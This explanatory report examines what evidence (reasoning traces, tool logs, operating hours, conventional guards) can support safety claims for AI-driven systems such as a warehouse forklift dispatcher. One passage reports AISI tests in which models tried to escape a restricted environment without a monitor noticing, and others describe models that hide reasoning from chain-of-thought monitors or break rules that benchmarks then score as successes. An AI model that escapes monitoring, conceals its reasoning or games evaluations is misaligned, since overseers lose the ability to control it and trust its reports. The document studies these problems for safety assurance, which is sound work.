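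A reviewer also has to check the information in a trace, not just read it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, separates the information that influenced a decision from the information that justifies it. For example, an outdated note that aisle 4 is clear can cause a reset without justifying it. A trace that mentions the note records the influence correctly, but the reviewer still needs a second source, such as the badge system, to find out whether the aisle was clear.

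An assessor who distrusts the reasoning trace could ignore it and look only at what the agent does. AISI tested such a monitor in simulations where models tried to escape a restricted computing environment. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected environment, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, against less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused in 64% of the runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complicated steps.

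Checking actions alone therefore misses some misbehaviour, and reading the reasoning might catch some of it. But a monitor and a trace link must meet different standards. A monitor that catches nine in ten harmful resets is useful as one safeguard among several, but an assessor would reject a traceability matrix if a tenth of its links pointed to the wrong code. Most researchers in this field study monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how far people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A model can be fairly monitorable and still give a false account of a particular safety stop.

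### Are newer models easier to read?

A new version of the dispatcher's model would have to pass the four tests again, and recent results suggest that newer models may do worse on them.

OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought. According to The Stack, AISI's review of GPT-6 Astra had found by September 2026 that the model could control its reasoning text better than its predecessors and solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

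In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training, before developers had adapted them to any task, were also better at reasoning without writing. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase its control over its reasoning text, as could training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve, because better text prediction is part of what makes a model more capable.

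They also call their two measurements imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether models with more control over their reasoning are harder to monitor. Developers may be able to reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models to keep as much information about their output as possible in their reasoning. This largely restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to read, and improved it in models that they hadn't. A forklift team can't train a supplier's model this way, but it could ask the supplier to do so and to measure monitorability in each new version.

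### Which jobs could a reasoning trace support?

Reasoning traces are most useful for one of the four jobs that trace links do, finding behaviour that nobody requested. If the dispatcher writes that it will reset truck 7 because the order is late, although a picker is standing nearby, the team has found something like `resume_after_10s`, and may have found it in a trial before anyone gets hurt. A trace that reveals a forbidden reason justifies an investigation, but a thousand traces that cite R4 don't show that the dispatcher has no other reasons, because models often leave out what influenced them.

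Traces can also suggest which test conditions to vary, as with the picker and the late order, and they may help an engineer work out why a test failed. The traceability link still has to run from R4 to a test and its result, and the team can record it without any reasoning text.

When the prompt or the model changes, the team can run the same situations through the old and new versions and compare their reasoning traces. If the new version no longer mentions R4 after a safety stop, the team knows to investigate that first. The team still has to repeat its other tests.

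Traces help least with showing that every requirement has an implementation. If R4 appears in a trace, that shows the rule was in the prompt or reached the model some other way. Neither the mention in the trace nor the sentence in the prompt makes the dispatcher obey the rule.

Iyenghar, who works within a certification group, reports no case in which an assessor accepted a reasoning trace as evidence. The study didn't survey certifiers, so there may be cases it missed. Iyenghar recommends strict rules in the prompt and independent validation by people.

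Regulators have taken some interest in whether reasoning is readable. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file reports on monitorability with the European AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). A forklift assessor could use such a report to decide how much weight to give the dispatcher's traces, but because the report describes a model in general, the assessor would still need separate evidence that the dispatcher obeys R4.

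## What can tool logs and run records prove?

A reasoning trace is the dispatcher's own account of its work. The software around the model records the same events in a tool log. When the dispatcher sends truck 7 a route, the program that passes on the command logs the call, its arguments, the result and the time. That entry doesn't depend on the model's stated reasons, which may be incomplete or wrong.

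Run records often mix the two. In their June 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues label each connection in a record as instrumented if it came from the software that runs the agent, inferred if a person or model judged it afterwards, and declared if it came from the agent itself. The log entry for truck 7's route is instrumented. An engineer's finding that an old note caused the call is inferred, and the dispatcher's statement that it followed R4 is declared. Wang and colleagues rate declared connections as the weakest, so an assessor needs to know which kind each connection is.

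### What a sound log needs

A log entry is of little use unless the team can show which system produced it. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, includes six things in the system under assessment: the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions, and the environment, which includes the users. Changing any of them may change what the agent does, so each entry should identify the exact version of each. A model's product name isn't enough if the supplier can update the model behind it. A team with its own copy of the model can record a digest of the weights, a short code that changes if the file changes.

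The log must also be complete. If the dispatcher can reach a truck through a command line that bypasses the logging program, the log can miss a dangerous command even when every entry is accurate. The log should also include refused and failed calls, because a dispatcher that repeatedly tries to reset a truck beside a person has a fault even if every attempt fails. Numbering the entries makes it easier to notice when one has disappeared.

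The entries come from several machines, and if their clocks disagree, the log can show events in the wrong order. Suppose a picker walks into zone A3 at 09:14:08 and the dispatcher sends a truck there at 09:14:09. If its clock is two seconds fast, the badge system records the picker's arrival at 09:14:10, and the log wrongly shows that the zone was empty when the dispatcher sent the truck.

The assessor also has to trust that nobody has edited the log, which the manufacturer usually holds. A common protection is to give each entry a digest computed from its own text and the previous entry's digest. Changing an old entry changes every digest after it, and an assessor who received last week's digest can detect the change. The digests don't stop the software from writing a false entry.

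Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary logged records from tamper-evident records, in which later changes are detectable, and attested records, which a trusted component confirms. The descriptions of the systems they reviewed did not establish that any records were tamper-evident or attested. Tamper-evident logging is familiar in ordinary software, so a forklift team could add it, but the team shouldn't assume that an agent-monitoring product already includes it.

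To replay a decision, the team needs the sampling settings and everything the model received: the full prompt, the notes it looked up, the tool results and the state of the warehouse at that moment. With these, the team can repeat a situation 50 times and change one fact at a time, as it did with the late order.

A team has no standard test for whether its records are good enough. Wang and colleagues surveyed 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the whole chain of an agent's evidence, tool calls, memory and recovery from failure. The survey is selective and had no independent second rater, so it may have missed one. Until such a benchmark exists, a team could plant known faults in trial runs and see whether an engineer can find them from the log alone.

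### Checking every call against a requirement

The dispatcher commands trucks through a tool, `send_route`, which takes a truck and a list of zones. Suppose the team adds a requirement, R5: never send a truck a route through an occupied zone. A short conventional program can check R5 by comparing the zones in each logged call with the badge system's record for the same moment. The entries are invented:

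| Time | Logged call | Occupied zones | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | `send_route(truck 7: A1, A2, D2)` | A3 | Pass |
| 09:14:09 | `send_route(truck 9: A1, A3, D1)` | A3 | **Violation** |
| 09:15:30 | `send_route(truck 4: B1, B2)` | No reading from B2 | Undecided |

This links requirement R5 to behaviour. A reviewer can trace R5 to a readable rule, and the rule to every call it covered, without interpreting weights or reasoning text. If the team runs the check in trials, it can enter the result in the test column of its traceability matrix before the trucks go into service.

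To write the rule, the team has to make R5 precise. A zone may be empty when the dispatcher sends the route and occupied 40 seconds later when the truck arrives. The program above would pass that call, so if R5 is meant to cover the arrival too, the log needs the truck's position as well as its orders. The team also has to decide how to treat missing readings, because counting the third call as a pass would make the results look better each time a badge reader failed.

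Careful programming may not catch a misinterpreted rule. Huang checked 20 rules against 456 recorded runs with two separately written programs, which agreed on all 9,120 verdicts. Huang notes that this agreement shows the code is probably right but doesn't test the interpretation of the rules, which both programs shared.

The log also lets the team trace backward from the agent's actions to the requirements, which the weights don't allow. A dispatcher has a limited list of tools, so the team can check which requirement justifies each kind of call. If the log contains calls to `reset_truck` and no requirement mentions remote resets, that function is an orphan. The check is much weaker if one of the tools is a command line, because a single kind of call can then do almost anything.

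Before relying on a record with no violations, the team should count how many calls tested the rule. Suppose the dispatcher made 3,000 calls in trials without violating R5, but the shortest route crossed an occupied zone in only 60 of them. A dispatcher that ignored people would probably have passed the other 2,940. The evidence is closer to 60 tests than 3,000. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate when the shortest route crosses an occupied zone is therefore about 5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 tests would give.

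### A ledger for 456 runs

Huang's runs come from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent does customer service for a telephone company. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attempted 114 tasks four times each with a simulated customer. That model dates from early 2025, so the failure counts are weak evidence about current agents, and the comparison between methods of checking is more useful.

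One of the 20 rules forbids the agent from restoring a suspended line after it has read that the customer's contract has ended. This situation arose in 32 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30. In one of them, it received a record showing that the contract had ended on 31 January 2025, restored the line after the customer paid an overdue bill, and handed the customer over to a person. The benchmark scored this run as a success because the task required only the hand-over. It also passed 21 of the other 29 runs in which the agent broke the rule.

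Huang then added methods one at a time and counted the runs that at least one of them had flagged:

| Method added | Total runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own score | 231 |
| Rules checked against the log | 391 |
| Check that recorded facts supported certain actions | 401 |
| Monitor trained to predict failure early in a run | 407 |

The third method caught a run that broke no rule. The agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB of data, said that plenty was left, and then sold the customer another gigabyte for $2. It had checked the usage and the price, as the rules required, and sold less than the 2 GB limit. But the sale was valid only if the customer had run out of data, and the agent's own readings showed that the customer had not.

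The monitor learned from the benchmark's scores. It detected 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark marked as failures, but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. Huang concludes that two sources of evidence that share the same labels count as one source. Likewise, if the forklift team trains a monitor on which deliveries arrived on time, a good score from that monitor is not evidence about R5.

Huang puts the results in a ledger, which records for each requirement which system the evidence came from, how strong it is, and what it establishes. A requirement is "established" if the evidence meets a standard set for it, "addressed" if some method could decide it but the evidence falls short, and "unaddressed" if no method in use could. Applied to R5, the ledger might look like this:

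| Version of R5 | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No violation in the trials, by the badge records | 3,000 calls checked, 60 of them relevant | Established for the trials only |
| Violation rate below 0.1% when a zone is occupied | The same 60 calls | Addressed, not established |
| No route through a zone that really has somebody in it | None, because visitors don't wear badges | Unaddressed |

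The last two rows show that the team has demonstrated little of R5, although the first row seems to show that it holds. In Huang's study, 7 of the 20 rules reached the equivalent of the first row. None reached the second, because the recorded runs weren't a sample from any defined pattern of real use.

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs. Huang includes them in the "residual", along with every requirement that the evidence didn't establish, and warns against treating them as compliant. Each method checks only what it was designed to check, so finding a fault that no rule covers would take an independent audit or a new rule. The methods in the study were also simple stand-ins for more developed tools, and better versions might flag some of the 49.

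### What the log leaves out

A log may show that the dispatcher read the note "aisle 4 clear" and then reset truck 7, but that doesn't prove the note caused the reset. Wang and colleagues deliberately exclude "happened before" from the connections in their scheme. To learn whether one event depended on another, an engineer usually has to replay the run without the first event or trace how its information spread.

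The log can sometimes rule out a reason, as it did with the customer who had plenty of data left, but it can't confirm one in the same way. Suppose two dispatchers avoid zone A3, one because a picker is there and the other because A3 is last in the list. Their log entries would be identical until the list changed.

Huang shows that some requirements can't be expressed as a rule about a single run. Two examples are "give the same answer when the situation repeats" and "don't let an irrelevant detail change the decision." Both require comparing runs, and often one of those runs never took place. For example, the record of truck 7's safety stop with an hour to spare contains nothing about what the dispatcher would have done if the order had been late.

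A log can also mislead when every entry in it is true. Huang describes a failure in which somebody selects accurate facts to lead an agent to the wrong decision. A similar failure can happen to a forklift team by accident. If the warehouse software passes on readings only from zones with working badge readers, the dispatcher receives correct information about only part of the building. The log then shows sensible decisions based on true readings, and none of the methods in Huang's study would flag them.

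### Failure-free hours

Run records can also support a different kind of argument, that a system has worked for so long without a dangerous failure that its failure rate must be low. The forklift's person detector is a simpler example than the dispatcher, because every truck has one. Suppose that its dangerous failures happen at a constant average rate of *p* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *t* hours is then:

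e^(−*pt*)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the team needs this chance to be at most 5%. That happens when *pt* reaches the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, so *t* must be at least 3/*p*. The same rule gave 3/*n* for test images without a miss.

For the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, the team would need 3 million hours without one, or 342 years of a single truck running day and night. The figures for the four levels in continuous use are:

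| Level | Dangerous failures, fewer than | Failure-free hours needed | One truck | 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,200 years | 342 years |

A single dangerous failure during that time would raise the SIL 2 figure to about 4.7 million hours. A large fleet might accumulate enough hours for SIL 2, but the calculation depends on assumptions that are hard to satisfy.

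The most awkward assumption is that somebody notices every dangerous failure. If the detector misses a kneeling picker who then moves out of the way, the log looks normal because it shows an empty aisle. The team needs another source of evidence, such as a laser scanner recording alongside the camera or people who review samples of the video. Without one, the team counts only collisions, and the true failure rate could be much higher than the recorded one.

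The past hours must also resemble future ones. Night shifts in an empty warehouse add to the total without testing the detector, so encounters with people are a better unit than hours. Pooling hours across a fleet has the same problem, because 100 trucks with identical software share any blind spot. If nobody kneels in the aisles of their warehouses, all 100 can run for years without testing whether the detector recognizes kneeling people. A fleet helps even less with the dispatcher, because one dispatcher controlling 100 trucks for an hour adds only one hour to its own record.

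Huang gives an example of how repeating tasks affects these bounds. The agent never broke a rule that applied in all 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66%. But they consist of 114 tasks repeated four times, and an agent that handles a task correctly once is likely to do so again. Counting each task once raises the bound to 1 − 0.05^(1/114), or about 2.6%.

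### Why an update can reset the count

All of these hours have to come from the same system. If the supplier retrains the detector every month, a fleet of 100 trucks running day and night collects about 73,000 hours on each version, which supports a bound of one dangerous failure in roughly 24,000 hours. That rate is 41 times the limit for SIL 2. To reach 3 million hours within a month, the supplier would need more than 4,000 trucks.

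With conventional software, the team can often keep its count after a change, because it can confirm from the code that, for example, an update to the truck's display didn't affect `check_distance`. It can't get that assurance after retraining a detector or rewording a prompt. Huang treats a new model, prompt or set of tools as a new deployment and requires an argument for carrying over any earlier evidence.

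To help support that argument, the team can run the new detector on stored images from thousands of past encounters and look for people the old version found and the new one misses. If there are none, the old version's hours may deserve some weight, but how much depends on how well the stored images cover what the trucks will meet.

This works less well for the dispatcher. Once the new version chooses a different truck, the rest of the record follows from a choice it did not make. Huang met the same limit when replaying the forbidden restorations through a program that blocks them. The replay showed that the program would have refused all 30 calls, but not what the agent would have done next.

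### Proven-in-use evidence and EU logging duties

Functional-safety standards already allow operating history as evidence. Under IEC 61508, a developer can argue that a component is "proven in use" if a specific version has run long enough, in similar conditions and with adequate failure reporting, to show that dangerous systematic faults are sufficiently unlikely. ISO 26262 has its own proven-in-use argument, and DO-178C lets developers propose product service history as an alternative method.

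The proven-in-use route suits components that stay the same for years. A detector with frozen weights could qualify in principle, but a dispatcher that its supplier updates every few weeks would hardly have time to. The rules may soon become clearer, as Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists new wording, explanations and examples on proven in use among the changes to Part 7. Voting on that part closed on 13 November 2026. The entry doesn't mention learned components.

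*Article 12* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring in service. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* advises developers to decide what to log based on their risk assessment.

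More detailed standards are in development. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes a draft international standard with common requirements and an information model for logged events. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that this draft had reached its final stage and a European counterpart had gone out for comment, but neither was complete.

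Article 12 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws. Under the same amendment, Article 12 won't apply directly to machinery such as the forklift. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

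These duties may not apply to the dispatcher. Under the amendment, AI that only improves efficiency or performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A dispatcher that assigns pallets to trucks with independent brakes might qualify for this exemption, but one that can call `reset_truck` probably wouldn't.

The EU Machinery Regulation's logging rules become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any intervention in that software. Manufacturers must enable a log of interventions and safety-software versions that is kept for five years after each upload. Systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. "Self-evolving" fits a detector that keeps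 learning in service better than one with frozen weights.

| | AI Act, Article 12 | Machinery Regulation | Proven in use, IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the records | Identify risks and major changes, and monitor use | Show an authority that the machine conforms | Show that a component is reliable enough |
| Contents | Relevant events, chosen by the developer | Interventions, software versions and some safety decisions | Operating time, conditions, version and failures |
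| Failure-free operation needed | None specified | None specified | Depends on the integrity level |

A manufacturer could comply with both laws and still be unable to make a proven-in-use case. Even with 100 trucks, a SIL 2 argument needs more than three years of records, but the Machinery Regulation requires decision data to be kept for only one year. The regulation also limits the purpose of those records to answering a national authority's request. A team that hopes to use its operating history as safety evidence therefore needs its own log from the first day of service, including operating hours, encounters with people and an independent record of the encounters the detector missed.

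## Can a conventional safeguard carry the traceability burden?

The dispatcher does not need years of failure-free records if something else reliably stops the forklift in time. The laser scanner, its hand-written code and the brakes do this. Together they form a guard that overrides the dispatcher whenever anything comes within 3.1 m.

The conventional trace table already covers every part of the guard and needs no row for the dispatcher. An assessor doesn't need to read the dispatcher's weights or reasoning traces, because the safety calculation does not rely on the dispatcher to avoid people. This works only if the guard is independent of the dispatcher, the truck can reach a safe state in time, and simple sensors can detect the hazard.

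### Keeping the dispatcher out of the guard

IEC 61508 lets a control system such as the dispatcher stay outside the safety-related system on four conditions, summarised in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To*, a help page that reproduces IEC guidance. The developer must:

- assume that the control system fails dangerously more than once in 100,000 hours
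- show that it does no worse than the assumed rate
- determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes
- keep it separate and independent from every safety-related system

The team can address the third condition by listing every command the language model can send to a truck, then assuming that it sends the worst one at the worst moment. This avoids having to list everything the model might decide to do, which nobody can.

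| What the dispatcher might do | What prevents harm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Command a speed of 3 m/s | The truck's own speed limiter | R3 |
| Restart a truck after a safety stop | Only a button on the truck can reset it | R4 |
| Shorten the scanner's trigger distance | Only an engineer with a cable and a key can change the setting | R6 (new) |
| Flood the truck with messages so that the braking code runs late | The guard has its own processor | R7 (new) |

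R6 and R7 need designs and tests like any other requirement. R4 also means taking away the dispatcher's `reset_truck` tool.

The dispatcher and the guard can also fail together even if no command passes between them. For example, a failing battery could both corrupt the truck's route and weaken its brakes, so the guard would fail just when it was needed.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

The aviation standard ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls this arrangement run-time assurance. It was written with drones in mind, though it may also suit crewed aircraft. It allows a component without the usual development evidence, such as a learned autopilot, to control the aircraft when conventional components surround it. An input manager checks the sensor data, and a safety monitor watches for dangerous behaviour. If the monitor detects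 any, a switch transfers control to a recovery function.

The designer sets two distance limits. On the forklift, the monitor triggers the brakes at the outer limit of 3.1 m, and the truck must never get closer than the inner limit of 0.5 m. The distance between the limits gives the truck room to stop. If the truck gets closer than 0.5 m, the guard has failed even if nobody is hurt.

ASTM also requires the designer to work out the guard's coverage, the conditions in which a monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. Suppose a wet floor halves the truck's deceleration to 0.5 m/s². The scanner still detects the person at 3.1 m, but the truck hits them at about 1.2 m/s. If an arm reaches out from a shelf above the scanner's beam, the brakes would work but nothing triggers them. Both cases are outside the coverage, and ASTM allows the system to operate only inside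 it. The warehouse could bring the wet floor within the coverage by limiting trucks to 1.4 m/s, at which they need about 2.4 m to stop.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including FAA and Boeing engineers who worked on the standard, say that the guard must be developed to the same level the guarded function would have needed. A Level A function therefore needs a Level A guard. This arrangement mostly moves the traceability burden to a smaller program that people can read, rather than reducing it. ASTM adds that designers shouldn't use a guard to make up for a badly designed component.

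### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

ASIL decomposition lets carmakers divide a demanding safety requirement between two parts, under the rules in Part 9 of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). Each part must be able to achieve the safety goal without the other, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). If the parts aren't independent enough, both keep the original ASIL.

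A table from No Magic, which makes modelling software, lists three permitted splits for ASIL D: C with A, B with B, or D with QM (quality management, meaning ordinary good practice with no safety grade). The D and QM split is the useful one for a learned component without trace links, because the conventional part then has to meet all the ASIL D requirements. Under a B and B split, the learned part would still have to meet the ASIL B requirements.

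Suppose a car must brake for pedestrians at ASIL D and has a learned camera detector and a conventional radar. To assign ASIL D to the radar and QM to the camera, the carmaker must show that the radar alone would brake for every pedestrian in time. If the radar misses people standing beside parked vans, the two parts aren't redundant, so the split is invalid. Automotive SPIN's *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011) notes that both parts must also lead to the same safe state, so a radar that stops the car can't share the requirement with a camera that steers around the pedestrian.

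The forklift's dispatcher is a simpler case because nobody relies on it to protect people. Part 9 has separate criteria for when parts with different levels coexist in one system.

### How often may the guard fail?

The guard's integrity level depends partly on how often the dispatcher creates a dangerous situation, such as sending a truck at somebody. Suppose it does this once in two years, or 0.5 times a year, and the company's risk assessment tolerates 0.001 accidents a year. The formula appears in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*, which also reproduces IEC guidance:

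accidents per year = dangerous situations per year × probability that the guard fails when needed

The guard may therefore fail on 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of occasions, or one in 500. Intertek (2026) reproduces the standard's tables, in which SIL 2 covers probabilities from 0.001 up to 0.01, so this guard needs SIL 2.

At 100 dangerous situations a year, the same division gives 0.00001, the strictest end of SIL 4. But IEC 61508 doesn't use this calculation above one situation a year. The calculation assumes that a routine test will often reveal a broken guard before it is needed. At 100 situations a year, a broken guard is needed within about four days on average, so nearly every dangerous failure leads to an accident. The standard therefore limits the guard's failure rate instead. Here the limit equals the tolerable accident rate of 0.001 a year, or about 0.11 per million hours, which is again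 SIL 2.

| Dangerous situations a year | What IEC 61508 limits | Guard's limit | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (once in 11 years) | Probability of failing when needed | 0.011 | SIL 1 |
| 0.5 | Probability of failing when needed | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| 10 | Dangerous failures per hour | 0.11 per million | SIL 2 |
| 100 | Dangerous failures per hour | 0.11 per million | SIL 2 |

The required safety integrity level (SIL) can depend on whether it is based on the probability of failure or the failure rate. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives a gas-flare example under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, which permits either measure for frequent demands. Calculated as a probability, the requirement rose from SIL 2 at 10 demands a year to SIL 3 at 20, while the limit on the failure rate stayed the same. The 2025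 draft of IEC 61508's third edition keeps separate tables for the two measures, according to IEC's contents list.

#### Little credit for a better agent

If the supplier improves the dispatcher from 100 dangerous situations a year to 10, the guard's target doesn't move. The actual risk hardly changes either. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* quotes a formula for the share of guard failures that lead to an accident:

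1 − e^(−*dT*/2)

*d* is the number of dangerous situations a year, and *T* is the number of years between tests of the guard. With one test a year, the share is practically 100% at 100 situations a year, 92% at 5, and 22% at 0.5.

The team takes credit for the dispatcher if it claims a rate below one situation a year. As the claimed rate falls from there to one in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years, the guard's permitted failures rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 88. Below that rate, the dispatcher no longer meets the first condition for staying outside the safety-related system, and it would need the evidence that the guard was meant to make unnecessary.

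The team would also have to prove the claim. To be 95% confident of fewer than 0.5 dangerous situations a year, it would need to run the same version of the dispatcher for about six years without one. A claim of fewer than 100 a year would need only 11 such days. It is usually better to assume the dispatcher is bad and build the guard for that. For the forklift, the team has no choice, because the industrial-truck standard requires performance level d for detecting people.

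### When a better agent weakens the guard

The multiplication also wrongly treats the guard's chance of failing as fixed, though that chance depends on the kinds of danger the agent creates.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that used a laser sensor and could trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at several stages of training, recorded the crashes each version caused without the monitor, and replayed them with the monitor switched on. They found that further training could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the network itself safer.

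The same could happen in the warehouse. Suppose one version of the dispatcher causes 100 dangerous situations in a simulated year. In 90 of them somebody is standing in the truck's path, and the guard always stops the truck in time. In the other 10 somebody steps out from between the racks, and the guard is too late in half of them, so there are 5 collisions. A new version causes only 30 dangerous situations, but it saves time by driving close to the racks, and 20 of the 30 involve somebody stepping out, so the number of collisions doubles to 10.

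Terrosi and colleagues used a simple vehicle that still drove poorly, so their result shows that the effect is possible, not that it is common. But it counts against ASTM's claim that run-time assurance lets developers upgrade the guarded component after certification with few changes to the approval. After an upgrade, the guard's code and trace links stay valid, but the estimate of how many accidents it prevents may not, so the team should test the guard again with each new dispatcher.

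### Hazards that a simple sensor can't recognise

The scanner works because it doesn't need to distinguish people from other objects. This becomes a problem when the truck has to pick up a pallet. Even at 0.3 m/s, the truck needs about 0.14 m to stop, so with the half-metre margin it would stop 0.64 m short of every load. To reach the load, it needs either a way to bypass the scanner over that distance or a sensor that can tell pallets from people.

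In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the second route for a robot working beside people. They call conventional sensors "semantically blind" and say this causes needless stops. In their prototype, a language model helps turn the text of a safety standard into a stopping rule, which engineers then check. The model isn't used once the robot is running. The rule requires the distance to a person to be at least the distance travelled during the system's delay plus 1.5 times the braking distance. For the forklift, that would be 0.6 m + 1.5 × 2 m = 3.6 m.

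The stopping rule is conventional and easy to trace, but the distance it uses comes from a neural network that finds people in camera images. The prototype isn't certified, and its designers describe it as a path towards performance level d. For hazards like this, the learned component is part of the guard and needs its own evidence, such as the data links and statistical bounds for the forklift's person detector.

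Needless stops waste time and reduce safety. If a truck stops for loose packaging 20 times a day and each reset takes three minutes, it loses an hour, and somebody will want to shrink the zone or bring back `resume_after_10s`. Hard braking can also cause accidents, for example when the vehicle behind can't stop. Terrosi and colleagues left such accidents out of their simulation, so it may make the monitor look better than it is. ASTM asks designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching between the agent and the recovery function.

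### Aircraft that can't simply stop

A forklift is safe once it stops, but an aircraft in flight needs a recovery function that can fly it. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learning autopilot that falls back first on a conventional recovery function and then on the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. In another of their examples, a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center ends its flight if it crosses a set boundary, to keep it from flying over a populated area.

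Neither solution suits a pilotless air taxi. Its recovery function would have to find a landing site and fly there, and it would have to meet the assurance level of the function it replaces. The conventional program would then do much of the work meant for the learned agent, and would lose the simplicity that made it easy to trace.

The US Air Force has already fitted F-16s with a guard of this kind, an automatic system to prevent crashes into the ground. ASTM uses such systems as a worked example. The pilot flies normally until impact is imminent, then an autopilot takes over, steers the aircraft away from the ground, and returns control once the flight path is clear. In the standard's terms, the pilot is the unassured component, because even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness.

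This is good evidence that an air force will let a conventional system override whoever is flying. It is weaker evidence for learned agents, which may get into danger in different ways and more often than trained pilots do. The F-16 system also protects against only one hazard, and its use in service doesn't by itself show how many crashes it has prevented.

### Harm inside the guarded limits

The dispatcher can also do harm without triggering the guard. Suppose it directs a truck to set down a pallet in front of a fire exit. The truck never exceeds 2 m/s, nobody is within 3.1 m, and every test in the trace table still passes.

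The team can add another guard, such as a short program that rejects any set-down point on a list of forbidden places. That program can be traced to a requirement in the usual way. But someone must first think to put the fire exit on the list, and the hazard analysis has more to cover when the agent is more capable and has more tools. Limiting the dispatcher to a fixed set of routes and set-down points keeps the analysis manageable.

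Some harm depends on the meaning of the agent's messages. If the dispatcher can message the staff, it might tell a picker that no trucks are using aisle 4 when one is on its way. The picker may then step out from between the racks without looking, the situation the scanner handles worst. No simple program can check every such message against the state of the warehouse. The team can remove the messaging tool or restrict it to fixed messages that a conventional program verifies. If it does neither and people rely on the messages to stay safe, the dispatcher is performing a safety function.

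## Can an agent write safety software or its trace links?

A learned agent can also write the guard's software instead of controlling anything in the warehouse. The truck then runs ordinary code, which engineers can trace, review and test like any other code. That code stays the same even if a supplier later retrains the agent.

But faults in that code still reach the truck. Compilers and test programs can also introduce or hide faults, so the standards already have rules for development tools. Most of these rules depend on whether anyone checks the tool's output.

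### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification means gathering evidence that developers can trust a tool to the extent that they use its output without checking it. In aviation, DO-178C defines when a tool needs qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, explains how to do it. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, summarises the three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
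- Criterion 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and developers use its result to drop or reduce some other check.
- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error, but no other check depends on it.

The criterion and the software level together give one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the most demanding:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
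| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1, testing the tool takes nearly as much rigour as testing Level A software. Developers may also have to repeat the work when the tool changes. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which gives guidance on airborne software, lists a new tool version among the changes whose impact developers should analyse. This is awkward if a supplier updates its model every few weeks.

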